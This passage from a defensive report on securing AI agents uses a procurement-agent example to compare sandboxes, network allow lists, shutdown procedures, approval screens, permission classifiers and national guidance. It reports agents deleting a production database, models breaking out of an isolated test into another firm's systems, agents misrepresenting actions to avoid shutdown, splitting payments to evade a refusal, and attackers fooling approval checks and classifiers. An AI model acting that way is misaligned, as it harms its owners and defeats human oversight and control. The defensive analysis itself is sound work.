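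A container encloses the whole agent and gives it a separate set of files, but it normally shares the host machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let the agent escape. The container's protection also depends on what the owner connects to it. If the container can write to the project folder, the agent can change the project. If it can reach the socket that controls Docker, a common program for running containers, it effectively has access to the host. Anthropic publishes an example container for teams to copy, but describes it as a convention rather than an enforcement boundary, because Claude Code also runs outside it. To enforce its use, a company needs separate software that controls which programs its employees can run.

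A virtual machine provides the strongest separation of the three because it has its own kernel and, in many cloud systems, its own virtualised hardware. Anthropic runs Claude Code's cloud sessions in virtual machines and keeps the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the machine. The agent inside receives only narrower credentials.

None of these layers can check whether a payment is legitimate. The procurement agent can pay the fraudster even from inside a perfectly sealed virtual machine, using the payment function it is allowed to call. The sandbox blocks the other routes to the bank, so that every payment has to pass the check that runs before that function.

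### Networks that refuse by default

A default-deny network blocks every connection except those on an allow list. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox runs commands in a separate network space whose only way out is through a proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy can't connect. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks each host's name against the list. According to OpenAI, Codex keeps the network off in its default local mode unless the user's configuration enables it.

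Besides the model service, the procurement agent needs to reach only three addresses: the email gateway, the contract database and the enforcement point for payments. The bank's address isn't on the list, so if the agent finds the bank's key in an old file, it can't connect to the bank from inside the sandbox to use the key.

The list of allowed hosts works as a firm limit only if nobody can extend it while the agent is running. When a command in Claude Code's manual mode tries to reach a new host, the user gets a prompt, and a tired user may approve the host. In the mode that skips prompts, the proxy allows unlisted hosts. The `strictAllowlist` setting makes the proxy refuse them in every mode. Claude Code ignores this setting in a project's own files, so a downloaded project can't control it.

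Data can also leave through an allowed address. By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't read encrypted traffic and relies on the host name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise its destination, and that allowing a broad site such as GitHub creates a path for stolen data.

Email is a wider gap for the procurement agent, since an ordinary mail service delivers to any address. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of capabilities that are especially dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The agent needs contracts and suppliers' emails to do its job, so its owner has to restrict external communication, for example by having the gateway send mail only to registered suppliers. This would keep contract prices from strangers but not from the rival paper company, which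 is registered, so the owner still needs labels that record who may read each contract.

### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

A message telling the agent to stop is only more text in its context. The model may overlook or misunderstand it, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down. A reliable stop mechanism therefore removes something the agent needs to act.

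*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. Without the model, the agent can't choose another action, but programs it has already started keep running and jobs it has scheduled will still start. The operator therefore has to withdraw the agent's credentials and network access as well.

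For the procurement agent, the operator should first set the enforcement point to refuse every payment, because that is the fastest way to prevent further losses. The operator can then revoke the agent's tokens, block its network and end its processes. The logs should be on another system so they survive for the investigation. The agent must not be able to restart itself, for instance through a scheduler it can edit. These steps do not recall a payment the bank has already accepted, so someone also has to call the bank.

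The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) recommends testing the emergency shutdown. The guidance covers only test environments, but a company running agents in production has just as much reason to test its own shutdown, because a test can reveal a forgotten credential or a scheduled job that nobody knew about.

A stop prevents more harm the sooner someone uses it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. In 30 minutes, the procurement agent could spend its daily allowance of $20,000 in four payments. The spending limit caps that loss, and the stop prevents the agent from starting again the next day.

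### Documented failures

Baracaldo describes a coding agent that deleted a production database protected only by an instruction. OpenAI reports a similar gap in tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models. The testers told OpenAI's models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given the models access to the public internet.

In July 2026, a UK government-backed safety assessment found 19 instances in ten evaluation runs where agents took actions involving real people or organisations, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. *Cyber roundup*, from the accountancy body ICAEW, notes that the testers had not restricted the agents' access to the open internet. A default-deny network would have blocked many such actions in either set of tests, regardless of how the models interpreted their surroundings.

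The failure inside OpenAI the same month differed in that controls were in place. OpenAI had isolated its models for an internal security test, but they exploited previously unknown flaws and reached another company's systems. OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation, restricted internet access further and required monitoring of all tests in which its more capable models use tools.

### Why "cannot" depends on the code and the agent

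Even a constraint designed to meet all five conditions assumes that the enforcement code is correct. Let F be the set of outcomes a rule forbids, and R(a) the set of outcomes that agent a can bring about with its tools, its credentials, its skill and any flaws in the software around it. The constraint holds against that agent if

R(a) ∩ F = ∅

so that nothing the agent can bring about is forbidden. A more skilful model in the same harness has a larger R(a), because it can find and combine flaws that an earlier model missed. A sandbox that holds one model may therefore fail to hold its successor, although nobody has changed the sandbox. As Mascellino reports, the UK centre warns that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regular tests of whether an agent can bypass its safeguards, and it makes sense to repeat them whenever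 the company changes the model.

Some limits should hold longer than others as models improve. A sandbox has to contain arbitrary programs, which run on a kernel with millions of lines of code and may also reach other services the owner has made available. A payment function that accepts a supplier, an invoice and an amount gives the agent much less to attack. Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyse and test completely, is realistic for the payment function but not for the sandbox.

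Many engineers would argue that no control is perfect, and that several layers, good monitoring and reversible actions make up for the flaws in each. How much layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If two independent barriers each fail once in a hundred attempts, both fail together once in ten thousand. But barriers are often not independent. Two checks that read the same supplier register will both approve a fraudulent account if someone has tampered with the register. An agent that has passed the outer barrier can also make repeated attempts on the inner one.

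There is some evidence that monitoring helps. OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached the other company's systems. However, the monitors weren't running on that test, and OpenAI had improved them with hindsight before concluding this. A day's warning is useful against an intrusion that takes several days, but much less so against a bank transfer, which may take seconds.

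Reversibility is more useful for payments because the owner can build it in. If the payment service waits a day before the first transfer to any new account, the finance department has time to cancel it. The company can also keep old versions of supplier records and restore them after an unauthorised change. It can't undo disclosing contract prices to a competitor, so that action needs a limit that applies before it happens.

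Layers, monitoring and delays can therefore make up for some of the flaws in an enforced limit, but they are a poor substitute for one. They also have to meet the same conditions, because an agent that can edit the monitor's logs or shorten the one-day delay can remove these protections before it makes the payment.

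## Human approval and responsibility for the rules

The procurement agent's owner relies on both code and a person to control payments above $5,000. Code can hold a payment until a manager responds, but it can't make the manager read the request. People also set the limit, change it and grant exceptions, so a careless approval or rule change can undo a well-built control.

### A $12,000 payment waits for a manager

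Suppose the agent proposes to pay the registered paper supplier $12,000 for invoice 9102. The policy decision point determines that the payment needs review, so the enforcement point stores the request and passes it to an approval application. In AWS's guidance, this application holds the credentials that let the work resume, and the reviewer uses the application without handling those credentials. The agent must not have a login for the application, or it could approve its own payments.

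AWS recommends that each approval request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the run. The manager should give the reasoning the least weight, because a fraudulent email may have shaped it. Facts that ordinary code takes from company records are more useful, such as the matching purchase order and the date the supplier's bank details last changed.

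Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the screen matters. In one of their examples, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so only the file's history reveals the problem. The team gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

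| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from the summary could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the requests they should have refused.

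If the manager approves, the approval has to cover this payment and no other. The application can compute a digital fingerprint of the details on the screen:

h = H(agent, tool, supplier, invoice, amount, account)

The enforcement point computes the fingerprint h again just before it pays. If the agent has changed the amount to $12,500, the fingerprints differ and the enforcement point blocks the payment. The fingerprint should include the account number that the payment function will fetch from the supplier register. Otherwise someone could edit the register after the manager approves, and the money would go to the new account under a valid approval.

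*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) shows how easily a developer can get approval checks wrong. Jing's first version checked only the description of an approved action, so an attacker could get a file approved, swap its contents and have the system run it. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval. It blocked all of them after Jing limited each approval to a single use, recorded by the program that carries out the action.

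The approval also needs an expiry time, perhaps 24 hours for an invoice, and the decision point should still rule again before the payment.

AWS advises passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is refusal, because if silence counted as consent, a fraudster could get an invoice paid by sending it on a Friday evening, when nobody may be there to review it. The request might go to the manager's deputy after four hours and lapse after a day, with a notice to the accounts team so that the supplier doesn't wait indefinitely.

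Refusals need as much care as approvals, because an agent may look for another way to do what was refused. If the manager rejects the $12,000 payment, the agent might try three payments of $4,000, each of which it is allowed to make without approval. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Let the Agent Do It?* that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. The manager could then choose between "correct the amount and ask again" and "do not pay this invoice". If the manager chose the second, the enforcement point would block every later payment against invoice 9102.

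### Deciding which actions need a person

The agent shouldn't decide when to ask for human approval, because the mistake that leads it to a harmful action can also convince it that the action is routine. Jing told three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, then asked them to rule on 150 cases five times each. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One took "please execute this" as authorisation and permitted every dangerous operation.

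The designer or operator therefore has to set the list of actions that need approval in advance. Amazon Bedrock Agents, for instance, lets developers decide which tools run automatically and which need confirmation. The agent may ask for more approvals than the list requires, but it must not be able to skip a required one.

Impact and reversibility are sensible criteria for the list. For the procurement agent, they might give:

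| Action | Impact | Can the company undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a contract | Low | Nothing to undo | Run and log |
| Put a disputed invoice on hold | Moderate | Yes | Run and tell accounts |
| Pay a registered supplier up to $5,000 | Moderate | Rarely | Run within the daily limit |
| Pay a registered supplier more than $5,000 | High | Rarely | A manager approves |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Not after money has gone out | Forbid |

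The same operation can belong in different rows depending on its target. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which coding agents run scientific computing jobs, agents read freely and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. At the usual setting, writing anywhere else in the user's home folder needs approval, because the agent's own permission settings may be stored there. Submitting a job also needs approval, even for users who have turned off routine prompts.

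People disagree about what counts as risky, which is another reason to settle the list beforehand. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers and classify 125 actions by a coding agent. The "pragmatic" reviewer classed 87 as safe, and the "cautious" one classed 45 as safe. Human reviewers might differ more or less.

Leaving the list to each user doesn't seem to work well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action as it came up blocked 59.6% of these. People who first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked only 39.6%. They had set 81.4% of their rules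 to "ask", and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Yan didn't test rules written by an employer, but the result suggests that an owner should settle as many cases as possible with a yes or no in the rules themselves.

### How carefully people read approval requests

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably safe, so these rates don't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when they are reading something they want to read.

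Anthropic also tested this more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have taken less care than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the result in support of a product that replaces these prompts.

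Independent evidence also suggests fatigue, though less strongly. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% reported reading requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to present themselves favorably in such surveys. Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they had at most 18 plainly worded decisions to make.

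In one of Turan's simulations of reviewer fatigue, the reviewer is fully reliable for 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sends every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones get through, compared with 42% when it sends 64% of actions. The simulation assumes this pattern of fatigue, so it can't establish how quickly real people tire, but it does show how an attacker could exploit fatigue. A fraudster could send the manager fifty dull, genuine-looking invoices for $5,100 before the one they want the manager to miss.

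The obvious remedy is to prompt people less often, and a sandbox can remove most prompts by making many actions safe enough to run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures for OpenAI's Codex. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed human approval.

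Companies can also monitor the reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks and tracking whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise, since those who stop asking are probably approving requests without reviewing them. A finance department could also occasionally send the manager a fake invoice to test whether it gets caught.

### Classifiers that replace some of the prompts

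Anthropic and OpenAI now use a second model to answer many of the remaining approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only tools and edits inside the project run without a check, and a classifier decides whether to allow everything else. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and removes tool results so that text planted in them can't reach it. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

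OpenAI's Auto-review handles requests to act outside Codex's sandbox. It approved 713 of the 720 such requests in the sample. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, so the user had to answer only three requests.

The error rates depend heavily on the test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The table sets their results beside the companies' own:

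| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Claude Code: 52 real actions beyond what staff had authorised | 17% | Not measured |
| Claude Code: 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Claude Code: the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not measured |
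| Codex: invented actions beyond the user's request | 9.7% | Not measured |
| Claude Code: Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Claude Code: Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81.0% | Not given |

The 17% figure comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts that figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Over a third of the actions in their test were edits to project files, which the classifier never checked, and agents sometimes used an edit to do what they would otherwise have done with a command.

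In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

The best argument for these classifiers is that the realistic alternative is approval by a person who gets tired. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and auto mode's performance didn't decline during a session. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm.

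An attacker can practise against a classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented cases, and the miss rate was still 7% after Anthropic had strengthened auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. A careful person with few requests to review may well do better than the classifier, so Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

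For a coding agent that issues hundreds of varied commands, a classifier inside a sandbox is probably better than hundreds of approval prompts. The procurement agent has little use for a classifier because code already checks the amount and the supplier, and a manager should review the few payments above $5,000.

### Who writes the rules and who may change them

Accountants have long insisted that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. This separation of duties applies to the agent, so the buyer who ordered the paper doesn't approve the payment for it. It also applies to the rules. The finance department sets the limits, an engineer writes them in Cedar, and someone else in finance approves the finished version.

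The same principle can apply within the software. Jing's system has a planner that proposes actions, a gate that approves or rejects them, an executor that carries them out and an auditor that checks the record. In 313 test cases, it cut the rate of successful attacks from 98.3% to 30.8%, and to 7.7% after Jing added a sandbox. It also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Separation fails if the roles can collude, so an agent must not be able to satisfy an approval rule by asking another agent to approve.

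Every version of the policy needs a number, an author, an approver and a reason, and the company should keep old versions so it can restore one quickly. Jing stores a fingerprint of the policy file in a place the agent cannot write to, which exposes any unapproved edit.

Edits that loosen the rules can be hard to recognise, so requiring a second approval only for those edits may miss some of them. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) tested six written conditions meant to identify which edits to a data-sharing policy needed approval. The conditions missed 33 of the 69 edits that changed what the policy allowed or required. Eighteen of those edits narrowed a prohibition. Changing "never use bank details from an email" to "never use bank details from an unregistered sender's email" would narrow a prohibition in the same way and let the fraudulent supplier email through. A stricter reading of the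 conditions also flagged all 15 edits that had no effect. For a policy as short as the procurement agent's, it is simplest to have someone approve every edit.

The data behind the rules needs protection too. In the same study, six edits changed only how data was classified, yet all six changed what the policy allowed. For example, a clerk who can mark any firm as a registered supplier can in effect change the agent's limit.

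Before a new version takes effect, the owner can run it in log-only mode beside the current one. If finance wants to lower the limit to $3,000, a month of logs would show how many more payments a manager would have to approve. But the agent never receives the new refusals in log-only mode, so the logs can't show whether it would respond by splitting invoices.

After the change, someone should regularly read the refusals. OpenAI tracks how often users override Auto-review and which commands it flags most. For the procurement agent, a cluster of refusals could result from an attack, a rule that blocks legitimate work or an outdated supplier record, and each needs a different response.

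Some refused actions will justify an exception. If the company is preparing for a trade fair, finance might let the agent pay one printing firm up to $8,000 until 30 June. The exception should record the supplier, the amount, who requested it and who approved it. The decision point should enforce the end date, because people often forget to remove temporary rules.

Finally, one named person should be responsible for the harm the agent does under these rules and have the authority to change them or switch the agent off. The Australian Government's standard for agentic AI lists unclear accountability among the risks of deploying agents without governance. Without a named owner, finance can blame the engineers' code, the engineers can blame finance's limit, and both can blame the manager who clicked "approve". The manager is responsible for reading each request properly, but the owner is responsible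 for the whole system, which sends forty requests a day.

### Reconstructing a payment from the log

Suppose the company discovers in March that a $12,000 payment in January went to a fraudster. An investigator needs to know who did what, under which rule and on what information. Jing cites compliance guidance that requires a log to record the agent's identity, the person who authorised the action, the data the agent used and its sensitivity, the operation, the policy decision and a tamper-evident timestamp. AWS adds the reviewer's reason for the decision.

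For this payment, the log should also include the exact arguments, the source of the account number, the policy version, any exception that applied, the bank's response and a copy of the approval screen. Without that copy, nobody can tell whether the manager ignored a warning or never received one. If several agents handled the invoice, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) calls for an entry at each handoff.

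A tamper-proof log can still be incomplete. Jing's log silently lost 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. Hashes that link the records can't reveal one that never reached the log. The finance department can catch missing payments by comparing the log with the bank's statement, which it should do every month anyway.

### When strict rules lead people to bypass them

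One objection to strict rules is that people will work around those that slow them down, leaving the company worse off than with looser rules that everyone follows. There is good evidence that users of coding agents do work around such rules. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar permission rules inside OpenAI, including one that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

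*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents mishandling files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval. The reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

There is less evidence that strict rules drive staff to tools the company doesn't control. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. But this is a vendor's account of a customer, and it concerns people switching off checks in an approved tool.

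Most of this evidence is about frequent prompts rather than firm limits. A developer who must approve a hundred commands a day has a strong reason to write a broad exception, whereas a ban on changing bank details interrupts almost nobody. One way to limit the harm from broad exceptions may be to ignore standing permissions that allow any program to run, as auto mode does.

If the $5,000 limit results in forty requests a day for the manager, the owner should change it before the manager stops reading the requests. The owner could let the agent pay up to $15,000 when the invoice matches a purchase order that a person has already approved, so the manager can focus on invoices that don't match.

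## What national cyber security agencies recommend

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five partner agencies recommend policy decision points, explicit control flows and constraints that agents cannot override. The guidance is for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It has no legal force of its own, and engineers have to work out most of the details.

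### Six agencies and five groups of risk

ASD wrote the guidance with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. All five countries belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Australian edition came out on 1 May 2026. In an announcement dated 30 April, NSA (2026) "encouraged" organisations that use agents to adopt the measures. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) followed in July with small changes of wording. Its advice is to adopt agents "cautiously", where the Australian text has "with security in mind".

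The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with examples:

| Risk group | Source of the risk | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker compromises a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system is set up insecurely | A support agent keeps using an old authorisation after an attacker takes over its scheduling component |
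| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways nobody intended | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Connected agents and tools pass on one another's errors | Agents accept false output from other agents, and one then picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents handle a payment, and the logs don't show which one made the mistake |

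The agencies' main argument for checking permissions for every action comes from the support agent example. The company there checks permissions only when the agent starts, so the attacker can exploit an outdated permission for as long as the agent runs.

The groups overlap. The fraudulent supplier email is an attack on the agent's behaviour, but it does more damage if the agent has excessive privileges and is harder to investigate if the logs are poor. The list helps an owner think of what could go wrong, but it doesn't show which control to build first.

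### Low-risk tasks as a ceiling or a starting point

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They don't define low risk, but they ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A bank transfer is hard to call low risk by those criteria, because the company may never get the money back. Under a strict reading, the procurement agent could match invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments, but a person would have to release each one, so the agent would lose its authority to pay up to $5,000 alone.

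Other parts of the guidance fit poorly with that reading. The agencies recommend human approval for high-stakes actions and credentials issued only when an agent needs them for a privileged action. An organisation that gave its agents only harmless tasks would seem to have little use for these controls. The agencies also note that agents already support mission-critical work in defence and critical infrastructure.

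The agencies want oversight mechanisms that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself. For example, if an agent asked to summarise invoices tried to pay one, the approval rule would stop it.

The agencies also recommend phased deployment, in which an agent gains access and autonomy as evaluations justify it, and loses them after failures. In their conclusion, they advise beginning with low-risk tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate repeated this advice in July, telling organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. In August, its advice to individuals was stricter, and it told them to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

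For organisations, the advice makes more sense as a starting point. The procurement agent might spend its first three months preparing payments for a person to release, then pay invoices of up to $500 alone, and invoices of up to $5,000 only if the earlier stages went well. The agencies don't say what evidence would justify each step, so the owner has to decide that in advance. Otherwise the limit will probably rise because nothing has gone wrong yet, which is weak evidence of safety if nobody has tried to attack the agent.

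The agencies also ask organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all. Sometimes a company can drop a low-value process or automate it in a less risky way. The fixed invoice workflow, in which a model only extracts the invoice number and amount, is an example of less risky automation.

### Where the three controls appear

The guidance follows an agent through design, development, deployment and operation, and each part names its main readers. The controls are scattered across three of these parts:

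| Control | Location | What the agencies recommend | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy decision point | Deployment, under governance | Centralised decision points for each action | Vendors and operators |
| Policy decision point | Operation, under privileges and authentication | Continuous checks of identity and authorisation, through a centralised decision point for each request | Vendors and operators |
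| Explicit control flow | Design, under oversight mechanisms | Control flows that limit autonomous planning to authorised objectives and actions | Developers |
| Constraints agents cannot override | Deployment, under guardrails and constraints | "Declarative safety contracts" that contain such constraints | Vendors and operators |

An organisation that turns the guidance into a checklist could easily miss one of these entries, because the decision point appears only in the opening sentence of the governance section. The recommended practices listed below it are governance policies, legal accountability and staff training.

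The two entries on decision points also differ in scope. If the procurement agent starts a script that changes a file without sending a request to anyone, a rule for "each action" covers the change, but a rule for "each request" may not. The tests by Toyoda and colleagues showed how large that gap can be.

The agencies address their advice on explicit control flows to developers. A company that buys a finished agent probably can't add these control flows later, so it has to ask about them before it signs the contract. The advice on constraints that agents cannot override is for vendors and operators. But an operator can impose such a constraint only if the developer has provided a place to enforce it outside the agent, or if a service such as the bank can enforce it. The agencies partly cover this by suggesting that developers read the deployment advice and make sure their products can support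 it.

### What the guidance leaves undefined

The agencies don't provide a reference architecture, a standard layout of components that a company could copy. They recommend a decision point without mentioning an enforcement point. They don't specify what a request should contain or which of its fields the model may write. "Centralised" could mean one service that makes every decision, or one set of rules that many local engines apply.

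The guidance also doesn't settle what should happen when the decision point is unavailable. The agencies recommend fail-safe defaults, meaning that an agent should stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. They also recommend "graceful degradation", meaning that it should keep some functions working when others fail. An owner can satisfy both by choosing which tools stop during an outage and which keep working, but an owner who read only the second recommendation might let payments through.

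"Declarative safety contracts" is the least clear term. "Declarative" normally describes a statement of what must be true, rather than the steps for achieving it. That could mean a set of Cedar rules, a formal specification like VeriGuard's, or a paragraph in the system prompt that begins "You must never". The words "that agents cannot override" ought to exclude the prompt, but the agencies set no test for them. A vendor could claim that a deny list in a settings file complies, even if the agent can edit the file.

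"Explicit control flows" is nearly as open to interpretation. A developer could write the invoice workflow as a state machine or have a CaMeL-style interpreter run a fixed program. A less careful developer could write the steps into the prompt and call that a control flow.

The agencies also list strong and weak measures together without ranking them. Under guardrails, they recommend deny lists, safety policies in programming interfaces, machine-learning filters, and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. Elsewhere they recommend a clear hierarchy of instructions in the prompt. A company could follow two of these recommendations, the hierarchy and the second agent, and still have no limit that holds when a model is manipulated. The agencies' own warning that agents "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives" is a reason to rank the measures.

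Defence in depth reasonably answers part of this criticism. The agencies tell readers not to rely on a single mechanism, and an organisation that used every measure on the list would have some hard limits in place. But few organisations will use them all, and a company with time for only two needs to know which ones enforce hard limits.

Two of the agencies' other suggestions need care. The first is to have several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and to add a person when the stakes are high. If the agents run on the same model and read the same fraudulent email, they may all make the same mistake. The second is to score agents' reputations and reduce trust after unusual behaviour. Removing permissions from an agent that starts to act strangely is sensible, but a good score is a poor reason to grant more permissions, because an agent that has paid a thousand invoices correctly can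 still be fooled by the next email.

### How far the zero trust reference fills the gaps

Much of the missing detail was outside the agencies' aims. They wrote principles for very different organisations, and a layout that suited a bank might not suit a power station. They argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems and that organisations should secure them within existing frameworks. For how to do this, they refer readers to common zero trust principles and NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*.

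For the decision point, an engineer who follows that reference gets most of the architecture that the joint guidance omits. NIST would accept granting access for a whole session, but the joint guidance calls for a decision on each action, and the procurement agent's owner should follow the joint guidance here.

The reference is much less useful for the other two controls. NIST wrote its 2020 architecture to govern access to an organisation's resources, not the order of a language model's steps, and the architecture does not explain what a declarative safety contract is. The principle-level reply therefore answers the criticism for only one of the three controls.

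German and French guidance comes closer to filling the gap. In August 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, jointly published design principles that apply zero trust directly to systems built on language models. The principles cover topics such as authentication and authorisation, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and sandboxing.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI that starts from governance. The authority asks organisations to assess and limit risks beforehand, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Like the Five Eyes agencies, it largely leaves the choice of mechanism to the organisation.

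### Official reactions to the July incident

Twelve weeks after the joint guidance came out, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers. In a statement on 24 July, ASD (2026) used the incident to repeat its main recommendations: minimum permissions, human approval for high-impact actions, monitoring, logging, adversarial testing, checks on third-party tools, gradual deployment and isolation. It also called for "explicit limits on autonomous planning and execution", a broader version of the advice on control flows. ASD did not mention a policy decision point in the statement.

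ASD stressed that the test did not reflect normal deployment, because OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict risky cyber activity. That helps explain why the models attempted the intrusion, and models with safeguards on would probably try less often. It explains less about why they succeeded, since they got out partly by exploiting an unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, which would have been there with or without the safeguards.

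Later advice puts less weight on model safeguards. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 12 November, warns against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into a model. It is mainly for senior leaders responsible for cyber capability tests, including tests in which developers have reduced or disabled those safeguards. It recommends modelling how agents could misuse their tools, permissions and network access, and using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly.

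A separate incident report led the Australian Government to look at its own preparedness. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, examines an OpenAI incident that affected the government agency Services Australia. The reviewers found OpenAI's cooperation constructive after it disclosed the incident, but they judged the timing and method of the first disclosure inadequate. They also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious cyber activity but had not been designed to recognise and handle a novel incident of this kind.

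### The UK's interim advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already published its own advice alongside the joint guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* quotes the NCSC as saying that an organisation isn't ready to deploy an agent if it can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions. A company can check whether it can monitor and contain an agent, but understanding is harder because nobody can fully explain why a model chose a particular action. The agent's owner can at least insist on being able to reconstruct what the agent did and what information it used.

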